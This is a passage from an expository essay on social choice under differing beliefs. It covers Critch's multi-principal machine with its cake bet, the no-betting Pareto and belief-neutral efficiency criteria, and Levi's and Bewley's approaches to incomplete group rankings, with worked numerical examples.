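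For example, suppose the principals start with equal weights and the machine's sensor reads red ten times in a row. If principal 1 gave each red reading a probability of 0.8 and principal 2 gave it 0.4, each reading doubles principal 1's weight relative to principal 2's. After ten readings, the ratio of their weights is 1,024 to 1. If the principals had the same beliefs, they would always give a reading the same probability, so the weights would never change and the formula would reduce to Harsanyi's.

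Updating a linear pool on evidence gives more weight to whoever predicted that evidence better, but only on questions of fact. Critch's machine also gives that person more weight on questions of value. It acts as if one of the two principals has both the correct beliefs about the world and the utilities that the machine should satisfy. Critch calls the variable that links the beliefs to the utilities a fiction, since neither principal thinks a sensor reading is evidence about whose wishes matter.

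Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small version on a grid. Two principals wanted the agent to reach different squares. Principal 1 believed that every move would succeed, while principal 2 believed that one in five would fail. When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for principal 2's square, then turned toward principal 1's after eight moves. Principal 1 had given such a run a probability of 1, and principal 2 had given it 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 0.17, so principal 1's relative weight had grown about sixfold.

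In a second run, moves could go astray, and the first one did. Principal 1 had given that outcome a probability of zero, so principal 1's weight fell to zero. No later observation could raise it again, because the formula only multiplies the weight.

### A bet on the color of a cake

Critch's main example shows why the weights have to change. Alice and Bob own a robot that can give a whole cake to either of them or half to each. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensor and a 10 percent chance that it will look green. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Each knows what the other thinks, and neither cares what color the cake is.

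Suppose a policy gives Alice the whole cake if the sensor shows red and gives it to Bob if the sensor shows green. This amounts to a bet. Each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it, whereas sharing would give each of them 20, so both want the bet.

A robot can't carry out this policy by waiting for the reading and then maximizing a fixed weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's be 1 − r. Whatever the reading turns out to be, giving Alice the cake then scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and sharing it scores 20.

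- If r is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake whatever the color.
- If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, they share it whatever the color.
- If r is above 2/3, Alice gets the whole cake whatever the color.

At exactly 1/3, giving Bob the whole cake scores the same as sharing it, and the robot could use the color to break the tie. But Alice would never get more than half, so she would expect at most 20. At 2/3, the same is true of Bob. So with any fixed weights, at least one of them expects less than the 27 they would expect from the bet.

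Under Critch's formula, the color does affect the scores. With equal starting weights and the common factor of one half left out, the scores are as follows.

| Robot's action | Score after red | Score after green |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |
| Half each | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20 | 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

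The bet remains the best policy even if the starting weights are unequal, unless one person's weight is more than four and a half times the other's. But it is best only if the two people disagree strongly. If each were only 60 percent sure of their color, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and the robot would split the cake.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares the situation to a bet on trivia. If two people put $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, the answer matters to whoever holds the money, even though it would not affect any other decision either of them makes.

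### Sharing is better whatever the sensor shows

Whatever color appears, sharing gives Alice and Bob a total utility of 40, while the bet gives one of them 30 and the other nothing. If the robot weights its owners equally and only has to choose between these two results, it will split the cake. Before the reading, however, the bet is worth 27 + 27 = 54 under the rule, and sharing is worth 40.

The extra value comes from Alice and Bob's contradictory beliefs. Alice's probability that she wins and Bob's probability that he wins add up to 1.8, which makes the bet worth 1.8 × 30 = 54. Under any single set of beliefs, their chances would add up to one and the bet would be worth 30.

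The rule therefore violates *state-by-state dominance*, which requires a group to rank A at least as high as B if it considers A's outcome at least as good as B's in every state. The subsidy to the farmer is another violation, because the group considers paying it better than not paying it, yet would rather pay only in a flood than in every state. The farmer and the shopkeeper disagree about that choice, since the farmer would rather receive the subsidy in every state. So the rule can violate dominance even when the members have no unanimous preference.

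Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, prove that the conflict is general. They begin with a condition so weak that supporters of either principle should accept it: the group must rank A at least as high as B when every member does and A's outcome is also at least as good in every state. Given some standard assumptions about the preferences of the group and its members, the value of an option must then be

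γ × (the weighted average of the members' expected utilities) + (1 − γ) × (the expected utility by the group's own beliefs and values),

where γ is a number from 0 to 1. The group's own beliefs need not have any connection to the members'. Its values must be the same weighted average of the members' utilities, unless γ is zero.

At γ = 1, this is the person-by-person rule. If the members' tastes are diverse, the group can satisfy both the full unanimity condition and full state-by-state dominance only if everyone who counts shares the same beliefs. If their beliefs differ, full unanimity requires γ = 1 and full dominance requires γ = 0.

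Ceron and Vergopoulos compare the duel with an example in which following dominance seems worse than following unanimity. A father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years of study, up to a doctorate, for whichever child does better on the next school test. Each child's welfare is the number of years spent at university. Both children are pessimistic and think they have a one in three chance of coming first, so each expects 8/3 years from the contest and prefers the certain three. But the contest provides eight years of study in total whoever wins, while the two shorter degrees provide six, so a father who follows dominance would hold the contest even though neither child wants it.

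The example's appeal may come from a dislike of unequal treatment rather than from the children's agreement. If each child expected an even chance of winning, each would expect four years on average from the contest, and both would ask for it. Anyone who would still prefer that the father pay for two degrees is not relying on the children's agreement.

With an intermediate γ, a group can call off the duel and still pay for both degrees. The cake example fits the same pattern. In the table, members have equal weight and the figures are per-person averages.

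| Choice | By the members' own beliefs | By any single set of beliefs | What the group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duel or no duel | +0.10 or 0 | −2 or 0 | Allows the duel if γ is above 0.95 |
| Contest or two degrees | 2.67 or 3 | 4 or 3 | Pays for two degrees if γ is above 0.75 |
| Bet or shared cake | 27 or 20 | 15 or 20 | Takes the bet if γ is above 0.42 |

With a γ of 0.8, a group would stop the duel, educate both children and let the robot settle the bet. Ceron and Vergopoulos present this flexibility as an advantage, because they see serious arguments for both principles and don't want to choose between them. But the same group would stop two duelists who are each 85 percent sure of winning and allow two who are each 99 percent sure, even though the second pair's beliefs conflict more.

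### Consent and the incentive to cooperate

A simple defense of the person-by-person rule is that everyone agreed to the result. Alice and Bob choose the robot's policy together, each knowing what the other believes. An outsider who makes them share the cake leaves each worse off by their own judgment, without protecting anyone else.

Ceron and Vergopoulos add an argument about consistency. People who want the group to follow expected utility usually think that individuals are rational when they follow it. If the group may disregard what individuals conclude from their own probabilities, it is less clear why the group should follow the theory at all. State-by-state dominance is also a more compelling requirement for a person, who has one set of beliefs, than for a ranking that only summarizes what several people want.

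That last point helps if the ranking is only a summary. But a robot has to act on the ranking, and then one owner gets 30 and the other gets 0, instead of 27 each. Still, the owners could say they understood this when they made the bet.

Critch's own defense is the practical one that parties who own a system jointly have usually chosen to do so and can choose otherwise. Suppose Alice and Bob could each buy a separate robot and expect a utility of 23 after paying for it. A shared robot that always splits the cake is worth only 20 to each, so they would buy their own. They would keep a shared robot that settles their bet, because it is worth 27 to each. For two nations deciding whether to build a powerful AI system together, the alternative may be an arms race in which each has less time to make its own system safe. Critch and Russell say that preventing such races was Critch's main motivation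 for the work.

A Pareto optimal policy isn't always acceptable to both parties. A policy that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal, but Bob would refuse it. The starting weights have to give each party more than it could get alone, and Critch leaves finding such weights to later work.

Desai and colleagues note that a party that joins willingly may be tempted to end the cooperation once it starts losing. They simulated 100 runs from each point along the grid agent's path to estimate how much reward the losing principal could still expect. Principal 2's expected reward fell sharply when the agent turned toward the other square, and principal 1's collapsed after the first failed move. Critch and Russell likewise say that a contract with implicit bets will help only if the principals still uphold it after the bets are settled. A couple could probably accept losing a cake, but two nations have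 no court that could make the loser give up control of a military system, so the argument from cooperation is weakest in the case where Critch most wants it to work.

### Luck and fairness

An observer who thinks the sensor is equally likely to show either color would value the bet at 15 for each person and sharing at 20. On this view, each owner gives up 5 in expectation by betting, because both are overconfident, and a single reading decides which of them loses the bet.

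Over many observations, luck matters less and the weight moves toward the better forecaster. But if a hydrologist and the residents of a valley set up such a machine together and the hydrologist predicts the river better, the hydrologist gradually gains control over how much the residents' homes count in the machine's decisions. A supporter can reply that the residents accepted the terms, but they did so because they expected to predict the river better than the hydrologist, and their forecasts were the part of their judgment that deserved the least trust.

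In the reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* published by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), one reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality at all. The reviewer wrote that people often seem to prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favors somebody else. The rule can allow for some of this through the utilities. If Alice and Bob each valued a whole cake at only 22 because they disliked leaving the other with nothing, the bet would be worth 19.8 to each and the robot would split the cake. But the rule can't allow for the view that a sensor reading is the wrong basis for deciding who eats.

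### Whether honesty pays

Critch assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs. In practice, someone would have to ask them what they believe, and Critch warns that they might misreport their beliefs or exaggerate what they could get on their own. Another NIPS reviewer argued instead that the principals have a reason to supply an accurate model, because the machine favors whoever predicts its observations best, and that this removes the problem of cheating.

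The cake is a counterexample. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice reports her beliefs honestly, but Bob says he is only 50 percent sure of green. If the sensor shows green, Bob's weight of 0.5 is still enough above Alice's 0.1 that he gets the whole cake. If it shows red, his weight is 0.5 instead of 0.1, so sharing scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 28, which beats the 27 for giving Alice everything. Bob therefore gets the whole cake on green and half of it on red, which by his real beliefs is worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Alice expects only 18, less than the 20 she would get if they had agreed to share.

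Bob gains by misreporting because an honest report gives him more weight than he needs after green and almost none after red. Alice can misreport too. The table shows what each expects given their real beliefs, with Alice's figure first.

| | Bob reports 90 percent | Bob reports 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports 90 percent | 27 and 27 | 18 and 29 |
| Alice reports 50 percent | 29 and 18 | 20 and 20 |

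Each person does better by claiming to be 50 percent sure, whatever the other reports. If both do so, the robot splits the cake and they lose the gain from the bet. The reviewer is right that a principal who reports a badly wrong model will lose influence, but that doesn't make honest reporting the best strategy.

### Disagreement that survives discussion

Critch's theorem treats the principals' beliefs as final. Each knows what the other thinks and has decided not to change their mind, which Critch and Russell call a persistent disagreement. By Aumann's theorem, two people who update correctly can disagree in this way only if they started from different priors.

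Many disagreements arise simply because one person knows something the other doesn't. If Bob tested the sensor last week, his confidence is a reason for Alice to reconsider, and she would do better to ask what he saw than to bet against him. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for his information, but doesn't work out how the trade would work.

Unless the members trade or talk to each other, the rule doesn't use their combined knowledge. If the two people at the urn each draw a white ball, they both want a losing bet, and the group takes it under this rule, as it would under Mongin's compromise.

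## A middle view: ask whether any shared belief would support the agreement

Mongin would let a group disregard an agreement whenever the reasons behind it conflict, while the person-by-person rule requires the group to follow it regardless. After the 2008 financial crisis, several economists looked for something in between. Much financial trading is *speculative*, meaning that people trade only because their beliefs differ. The usual argument for allowing such trades is the ex ante Pareto condition, since nobody trades voluntarily without expecting to gain. A farmer's crop insurance and a bet between two strangers on the price of oil both satisfy that condition, but only the insurance reduces anyone's risk.

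Posner and Weyl, in *An FDA for Financial Innovation*, proposed requiring firms to get a government agency's approval before selling a new financial product, as drug makers must in the United States. The agency would assess whether people were likely to use the product more often for insurance than for gambling, so it would need a way to tell the two apart.

### A single probability that everyone could hold

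*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two trades. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so she trades her banana for his apple and both gain. In the second, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two in three chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one in three. They agree that Ann will take both dollars if it does and Bill will take both if it doesn't, so each expects $1.33. The two trades are mathematically identical, with two oil prices in place of two fruits. But unlike Alice and Bob, who differ only in taste, Ann and Bill can't both be right about the odds.

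Under their definition, one option *no-betting Pareto dominates* another if it meets two conditions.

- Everyone involved prefers it by their own beliefs. A person is involved if there is at least one state in which they are not indifferent between the two outcomes.
- There is a single probability distribution by which everyone involved would prefer it.

The shared belief that supports an agreement can be one that nobody holds. For example, Agnes gives her start-up a 90 percent chance of success, and Barry, an investor, gives it 30 percent. Barry puts in $1 million for half the profit, so he gains $4.5 million if the company succeeds and loses his $1 million if it fails. He expects to gain from the deal if the chance of success is above about 18 percent. Agnes risks no money, so she expects to gain at any chance above zero. A shared belief of 50 percent, which neither of them holds, would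 support the deal, and so would either person's own belief.

The shared belief must be a single probability. Kurata and Nakamura show that when people hold a set of probabilities, their agreement can be spurious even if they all hold the same set.

The duel and the bet on the color of the cake both fail the test, because no shared probabilities would make both people want to go ahead. The bookmaker's bet is worth t1 − p to person 1 and p − t2 to person 2, so a shared p supports it only if p is below t1 and above t2. Such a p exists only if t2 is below t1. The bet therefore fails with the original break-even probabilities of 0.3 for person 1 and 0.7 for person 2. If these are swapped, the bet passes, because any shared p between 0.3 and 0.7 supports it.

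The two people's gains add up to t1 − t2, whatever p is. At the original stakes, together they lose 0.4 whether or not E happens, and at the reversed stakes they gain 0.4. Gilboa and colleagues prove more generally that the second condition holds if and only if, for every way of weighting the utilities of the people involved, the option raises the weighted total in at least one state. If an agreement fails this condition, then under some weights the option is no better in any state, and a group with those weights has no reason to choose it, whatever its probabilities are. In the duel, equal weights have this effect, since the average utility is −2 whoever wins.

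### The same swap as a bet and as insurance

In *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, Crès and Tvede (2018) compare Ann and Bill with a second pair, Cai and Djal, who also swap a dollar for a dollar. Cai, like Ann, thinks the chance of a high oil price is two in three, and Djal, like Bill, thinks it is one in three. But Cai will have $2 if the price is high and 10 cents if it is low, as an oil producer might, and Djal will have the reverse. Cai promises Djal a dollar if the price is high, and Djal promises Cai a dollar if it is low. Each then has $1 in one case and $1.10 in the other.

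Ann and Bill care only about the average amount they receive. Cai and Djal dislike risk, and their utility is the logarithm of their money. For each person, the table gives the certain sum they would consider as good as their position before the swap, and the certain sum they would consider as good as their position after it.

| Belief used | Ann or Bill, before and after | Cai or Djal, before and after |
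|---|---|---|
| Their own | $1.00 and $1.33 | $0.74 and $1.03 |
| 50 percent | $1.00 and $1.00 | $0.45 and $1.05 |
| Their partner's | $1.00 and $0.67 | $0.27 and $1.07 |

Cai and Djal both gain under any of these beliefs, and any shared probability between about 22 and 78 percent would support their trade. Each gives up money in the state they consider more likely, because they have plenty of money in that state. Ann and Bill each give up money in the state they consider less likely, and there is no shared belief under which both gain.

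No pure bet can pass the test if the people start with nothing at risk and none of them enjoys risk for its own sake. Under any single belief, whatever one person expects to win, the others expect to lose, so at least one of them expects no gain and has no reason to take the risk.

### Why a group may still refuse

An agreement can pass the test and still conflict with the group's ranking. Suppose the break-even probabilities for persons 1 and 2 are 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, and the group gives E a probability of 0.8, which is outside the range that supports the bet. At that probability, the bet is worth −0.1 to person 1 and +0.5 to person 2. The group refuses the bet if it gives person 1 more than five times as much weight as person 2.

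The problem can also arise with equal weights, as it does for Dick and Jane. Both prefer option F to option G. Dick would prefer F at any probability of E below one in nine, and Jane at any below one in three, so both would prefer F at Dick's own probability of 0.1. But a group that weights them equally gives E a probability of 0.2 and chooses G. If the group had to follow every agreement that passed the test, the conflict with separate pooling would return.

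Gilboa and colleagues avoid this because they ask only whether society should endorse a particular trade that everyone involved wants, not how it should rank every option. They consider the averaging in the 2004 theorem more relevant to decisions that a country has to make as a whole, such as whether to go to war.

The test could not produce a complete ranking. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) gives an example where two steps each pass the test but their combination fails. Person 1 is certain that event E will happen, and person 2 is certain that it won't.

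| | Person 1's utility if E happens, and if not | Person 2's utility if E happens, and if not | Supporting probability of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | +2 and −1 | −3 and +2 | Between 1/3 and 2/5 |
| Second step | +2 and −3 | −1 and +2 | Between 3/5 and 2/3 |
| Both together | +4 and −4 | −4 and +4 | None |

Two people could therefore get a bet approved by splitting it into two steps. They can't do this if they start with nothing at risk and each step only moves existing money between them, because the first step would then be a pure bet.

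Gayer and colleagues also propose a stricter condition, which requires that everyone involved gain under each person's beliefs. Agnes and Barry's deal meets this condition because both gain whether the probability is 90 percent or 30 percent. The bet with break-even probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 fails it because person 1 has an expected loss of 0.2 under person 2's belief of 0.9.

A group always satisfies this condition if it uses a linear pool and a weighted sum of utilities with no negative weights. If the agreement raises everyone's expected utility under each member's probabilities, it also does so under any average of those probabilities, and so it raises the group's expected utility. A geometric pool doesn't guarantee this, because its probabilities can fall outside the members' range, as they did for the business partners.

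A drawback of the stricter condition is that some productive ventures fail it. Ada wants to work sixteen hours a day for three years on a company that she thinks has a 90 percent chance of success. Her investor, Babbage, thinks the chance is 30 percent, which is high enough for him to invest but, in his view, too low to justify her sacrifice. The deal passes the no-betting test, because both would want it if the chance of success were 90 percent. It fails the stricter condition, even though Ada knows best how much she minds the work.

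### Every mixture of the parties' beliefs

A bet can fail the no-betting test, but that doesn't show that refusing the bet is better, because everyone involved wants to take it. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, go further. They imagine a planner who knows that some people's beliefs are mistaken but doesn't know whose. The planner considers every *reasonable* belief, meaning every weighted average of the parties' beliefs that agrees with any overall statistics the parties all accept.

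An outcome is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, for every reasonable belief, some feasible alternative makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off when everyone's expected utility is calculated using that belief. The alternative can differ from belief to belief. An outcome is *belief-neutral efficient* if there is no such alternative under any reasonable belief.

One example is a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Joe thought the chance was 90 percent and Bob thought it was 10 percent. They had to cut the pillow open to find out. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 on a new pillow. Each man thought he had a 90 percent chance of winning, so each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100, or $35.

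Under Joe's belief, the bet transfers an average of $80 from Bob to Joe and destroys a pillow. Both would be better off if Bob paid Joe $80 and they left the pillow alone. Under Bob's belief, both would be better off if Joe paid Bob $80 instead, and for any mixture of their beliefs, some payment is better than the bet. The bet is therefore inefficient whoever is right about the pillow, while leaving the pillow alone is efficient.

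If the planner has chosen weights for people's utilities, a second definition compares two outcomes directly. One is *belief-neutral superior* to the other if its expected weighted total is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. This can overrule a unanimous preference even when nobody is betting. Suppose 100 motorists know that exactly five of them will crash, but each is sure it will be five of the others. A crash without a seat belt does $1,000 of damage, a belt prevents all of it, and the nuisance of wearing one is equivalent to a $20 loss. Every motorist would rather have no seat-belt law. Yet they all believe the group will lose $5,000 without a law and $2,000 with one, so the law is superior under every mixture of their beliefs.

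Often the result depends on which mixture of the beliefs is used. Suppose Bob had thought that the pillow was probably full of poison, and that destroying a poisonous pillow was worth $100 to the public. The bet would then have an expected total gain of $85 under Bob's belief and an expected total loss of $35 under Joe's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in such cases.

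### Two camps and a two-thirds rule

The same kind of agreement can arise over voting rules. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025), one camp wants an amendment to pass, the other wants it to fail, and each believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. Both camps therefore support a proposal to require a two-thirds majority for the amendment.

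Suppose the alternative is to toss a coin. The supporters prefer the two-thirds rule only if they think it gives the amendment a better than even chance, and the opponents only if they think the chance is worse than even. No shared belief about that chance could lead both groups to prefer the rule, so their agreement fails the no-betting test.

Nakada and colleagues judge a voting rule by each member's chance of being on the winning side. They require that, under every probability in some set, at least one member has a better than even chance. If a rule fails this test under some probability in the set, then under that probability everyone would do at least as well with the reverse rule, which always gives the opposite result. When the set contains every mixture of the voters' beliefs, the requirement is the same as belief-neutral efficiency where the only options are the rule and its reverse.

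A two-thirds rule can fail to meet this minimum. Suppose there are nine voters, exactly five will support a proposal, and any five are equally likely. The proposal falls short of the six votes it needs, so each voter has only a four in nine chance of being on the winning side. Simple majority voting by an odd number of people always meets the minimum, because more than half of them are on the winning side of every vote. Members can agree on this even if they disagree about how people will vote.

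### Who decides which beliefs are reasonable

Both approaches need someone to decide which beliefs count. Cochrane (2012), in *fda for financial innovation*, objected to Posner and Weyl's proposal because a drug regulator has a clear definition of success and randomized trials to test for it, while a financial regulator would have neither. The no-betting condition supplies a definition of success, and a regulator could check it without knowing what anyone believes. The parties would list the possible states, what each of them stood to gain or lose, and one probability distribution that justified the trade for all of them. But the regulator would still have to decide which utilities to use, and Gilboa and colleagues suggest guidelines for how cautious a pension fund or a hedge fund should be.

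The list of states is harder to constrain, because the no-betting test allows any shared belief. Suppose the duelists add a state in which both pistols misfire and each man goes home with his honor, an outcome both value at 1. Neither thinks this will happen, but a shared belief that it almost certainly will supports the duel, so the duel now passes the test. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that the states must be chosen with care. They still allow beliefs outside the parties' range because when people disagree, some of them, and possibly all, must be wrong.

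Using only mixtures of the parties' beliefs prevents this trick, since a mixture gives zero probability to anything that everyone has ruled out. But it also makes the planner share any mistake that everyone makes, as Brunnermeier and colleagues accept. They would let a planner with good independent evidence add beliefs to the set or remove them, but then the result depends on the planner's judgment.

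Neither approach detects the mistake in Mongin's urn example, where two people who have each drawn white want to make a losing bet. If they make it with an outsider, their shared belief supports it, and so does every mixture of their beliefs.

### Whether adults may bet

Darrell Duffie, a finance professor, doubts that anyone should try to stop these trades. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading Motivated by Differences in Beliefs* (2014), he imagines two investors who know that they disagree, know that no single belief would lead both of them to expect a gain, and still want to trade. If nobody else is harmed, he sees no good reason to prevent them. He regards beliefs as being as personal as tastes, and asks whether society should also stop an investor convinced that a market is in a bubble from betting against everyone else.

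One reply is that people treat beliefs and tastes differently in practice. Gayer and colleagues point out that people argue about whether a food is healthy, but not about whether someone else should prefer carrots to broccoli.

Brunnermeier and colleagues answer that each party to the bet is harming the other. Joe expects to gain $35 on average and expects Bob to lose $85, and Bob expects the same with the roles reversed. They would extend the principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others, and judge the harm by the beliefs of the person who acts. This seems to me a better reason for Joe to decline the bet than for anyone to forbid it, because Bob has consented and disputes that he is being harmed.

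The case for intervention is stronger when people bet with other people's money. A pension fund's members have not agreed to risk their retirement savings on its managers' unusual opinions. Gilboa and colleagues consider restrictions especially compelling in such cases. A committee that decides for others is in a similar position.

Crès and Tvede raise a different objection, which is that no regulator can restrict these trades consistently. They propose three conditions.

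1. The regulator approves any trade that everyone involved wants if they all have the same beliefs.
2. If it approves several such trades separately, it also approves them as a package.
3. If it approves a package of two unrelated trades, it also approves each one alone.

They prove that a regulator who meets all three must approve every trade the parties want. Suppose Ann trades with Cai, who shares her belief, and Bill trades with Djal, who shares his. The regulator must approve both trades, and therefore the package of the two. But everyone would end up with the same money if Ann traded with Bill and Cai traded with Djal instead. The package therefore also consists of those two trades, so the regulator must approve Ann and Bill's bet on its own.

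The no-betting test violates the second condition, since no shared belief supports both Ann's trade and Bill's. Crès and Tvede think it is intrusive to block trades merely because strangers elsewhere have different beliefs. This is a strong argument when a market regulator is deciding, but a weaker one when a committee has to adopt the whole package as its own decision, because the committee would be relying on contradictory beliefs about whether oil will probably be expensive.

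## Third view: the group may leave some options unranked

The no-betting test and the belief-neutral criterion both leave some pairs of options unranked. The philosopher Isaac Levi did not regard such gaps as a defect. In *Conflict and Social Agency* (1982), he argued that a person or a group can decide rationally while some of its conflicts remain unresolved. He used Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a son torn between devotion to his mother and joining the Free French. The son has to do one or the other, but he need not believe that his choice is best all things considered.

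Levi applied the same reasoning to groups. A government that wants to promote its citizens' interests may have no justified way to balance one citizen's interests against another's. In that case, it should not adopt an arbitrary balance just to have a complete ranking. He followed statisticians such as Jerzy Neyman and Abraham Wald, who thought it better to suspend judgment about a probability than to pick a number without grounds. When expected utility doesn't settle a choice, the group can use a second criterion, such as choosing the option with the best worst case.

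A person can also know the exact odds and still be undecided. Suppose an urn holds 1 red ball, 89 white and 10 blue. You can have a million dollars for certain, or a gamble on one draw that pays nothing on red, a million on white and five million on blue. The certain million has the higher expected utility only if the first million is worth more than ten times as much to you as the next four million. Levi saw no reason why a rational person must have an opinion about that ratio. Someone who has no opinion about it could take the certain million because its worst outcome is better, without ranking it above the gamble.

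### A set of probabilities in place of one

The economist Truman Bewley gave a rule for people who are undecided about the facts. Such a person has one utility function but a set of all the probability distributions they consider plausible. They rank A above B only if A has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

Suppose a government thinks the chance of severe global warming is between 40 and 60 percent. A sea wall would prevent damage of 100 if the warming happens and do nothing otherwise. The government wants the wall if it costs less than 40 and rejects it if it costs more than 60. At a cost of 50, it ranks neither option above the other. If it were indifferent, cutting the cost to 49 would make it prefer the wall, but at 49 it still ranks neither option above the other.

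### Whether beliefs and values may be mixed

A group can treat its members' disagreements in the same way, but it must decide which combinations of probabilities and utilities to consider. Levi kept a set of probabilities and a separate set of utilities, and allowed any option that is best under some pairing of one from each set. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish kept each person's probabilities paired with that person's utilities. The two approaches give different results in the duel.

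| Whose probabilities | Whose utilities | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|
| First man's | First man's | +0.10 |
| Second man's | Second man's | +0.10 |
| First man's | Second man's | −4.10 |
| Second man's | First man's | −4.10 |

If the group considers only the men's own outlooks, in the first two rows, it must allow the duel. Under Levi's rule, the group also considers the last two rows, where backing down is better, so it may choose either option, even though both men reject backing down. If the group then compares worst cases, it calls off the duel because the duel's worst outcome is −5 by either man's utilities.

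Levi defended this view by arguing that a group should look for agreement in its reasons before agreement about what to do. The group has two open questions, who would win and whose utilities to adopt, and answering one gives no evidence about the other. If it later concluded that the first man was more likely to win, it would have no reason to conclude that only his utilities mattered. In *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value*, Levi traced his dispute with critics, including Seidenfeld and his co-authors, to a disagreement about how far belief and value can be separated.

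Levi's approach still gives some shared preferences authority. *The Instability of Robust Aggregation* (Hild, 2001) describes a 1990 proposal by Levi in which the group considers how each person would evaluate the options using their own utilities and each other member's probabilities in turn. A shared preference is *robust* if everyone keeps it whichever member's probabilities they use. This is essentially the stricter condition that Gayer and colleagues later proposed.

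Pairing has a drawback too, because it rules out any outlook between the members'. If the group added the midpoint between Dick's and Jane's outlooks, it would have to permit an option they both reject. A group that is undecided between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 therefore can't consider 0.2, which is an odd restriction if the group is trying to find out which probability is right. The restriction makes more sense for two people who have stopped arguing about the facts and only want to avoid choices that both dislike.

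Hild objects that Levi's approach depends on how finely the group describes the outcomes, as the dessert example shows. The table gives what dessert is worth to Alice and Bob, calculated first with their own probabilities and then with each other's.

| Description | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dessert | 8 and 8 | 4 and 4 | 24 |
| Ice cream or pie | 8 and −8 | 4 and −20 | −16 |
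| Chocolate ice cream, vanilla ice cream or pie | 8 and 13 | 4 and −1 | 24 |

A group that adds up all four figures orders dessert under the first description, refuses it under the second, and orders it again under the third. Levi's permissive rule changes less, since it requires dessert under the first description and permits either choice under the other two. Hild proves that a rule of this kind is stable only if it ignores the exchanged evaluations and uses each person's own. Defenders of Levi's rule can give the same replies as defenders of ex post pooling.

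### When the members' ranges overlap

Members can also be undecided themselves. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, assume that the group and all its members follow Bewley's rule, and that each member cares about something to which the others are indifferent. They require that if every member considers A at least as good as B under all the probabilities that member finds plausible, the group does too. They prove that the group meets this condition if and only if

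- its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight, and
- every probability in its set is also in the set of each member who has positive weight.

So everyone can have positive weight only if the members' sets share at least one probability. In the paper's example, the European Commission evaluates a climate policy. The French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy at 10 to 50 percent, and the British government puts it at 40 to 60 percent. The Commission can respect both if it uses only probabilities from 40 to 50 percent.

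Contracts that affect only one country show why. Suppose the Commission used a probability of 30 percent, and Britain could pay 35 for a contract that pays 100 if the warming happens. Britain values the contract at 40 or more under every probability it considers plausible, and France is indifferent, but the Commission values it at 30 and refuses. If the Commission used 55 percent, it would stop France from selling the same contract for 52, although France expects to pay out at most 50.

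Overlapping ranges are plausible. Danan and his co-authors suggest that they could arise when people have different but consistent evidence, or when everyone starts from the same model without fully trusting it. But under the theorem, confident members have a lot of influence. If Britain were certain that the chance was 45 percent and had any weight, the Commission would have to use exactly 45 percent. Members who know this have a motive to overstate their confidence.

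Danan and colleagues prove that if the members each have a single probability and these differ, the group must still copy one person, even if it may leave options unranked. This is because a group that follows Bewley's rule has settled on one utility function, so the argument behind Mongin's theorem applies to each probability in its set. A group can always respect unanimity by ranking A above B only when every member does, but that group is undecided about values as well as facts.

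### Agreement among people with the same tastes

For members whose ranges don't overlap, Danan and colleagues propose a weaker condition. The group has to respect an agreement only when the members have the same tastes over all the outcomes involved, apart from the scale of their utilities. The group's utility must again be a weighted sum, but its probabilities can be any weighted averages of probabilities that members find plausible. The Commission could use any probability from 10 to 60 percent. The same limits would apply if the French range were only 10 to 30 percent, so the Commission could use 35 percent even though neither government would consider it plausible.

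Danan and colleagues show that, as long as everyone ranks some pair of outcomes the same way, a group that follows Bewley's rule respects all agreements between people with the same tastes if and only if it respects all robust agreements, meaning those that survive an exchange of beliefs. Under these assumptions, respecting same-taste agreements also protects robust agreements between people whose tastes differ.

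The group's set can range from a single probability, such as a linear pool, to all the mixtures of the members' beliefs. The largest set gives the belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier and his co-authors. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) also describes their criterion as a special case of this framework.

### Choosing between unranked options

A committee still has to choose something. Suppose the Commission uses 40 to 50 percent and the sea wall costs 45. The wall's net value is then between −5 and +5, so the Commission ranks it neither above nor below doing nothing. Danan and colleagues suggest scoring each option by

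α × (its lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (its highest),

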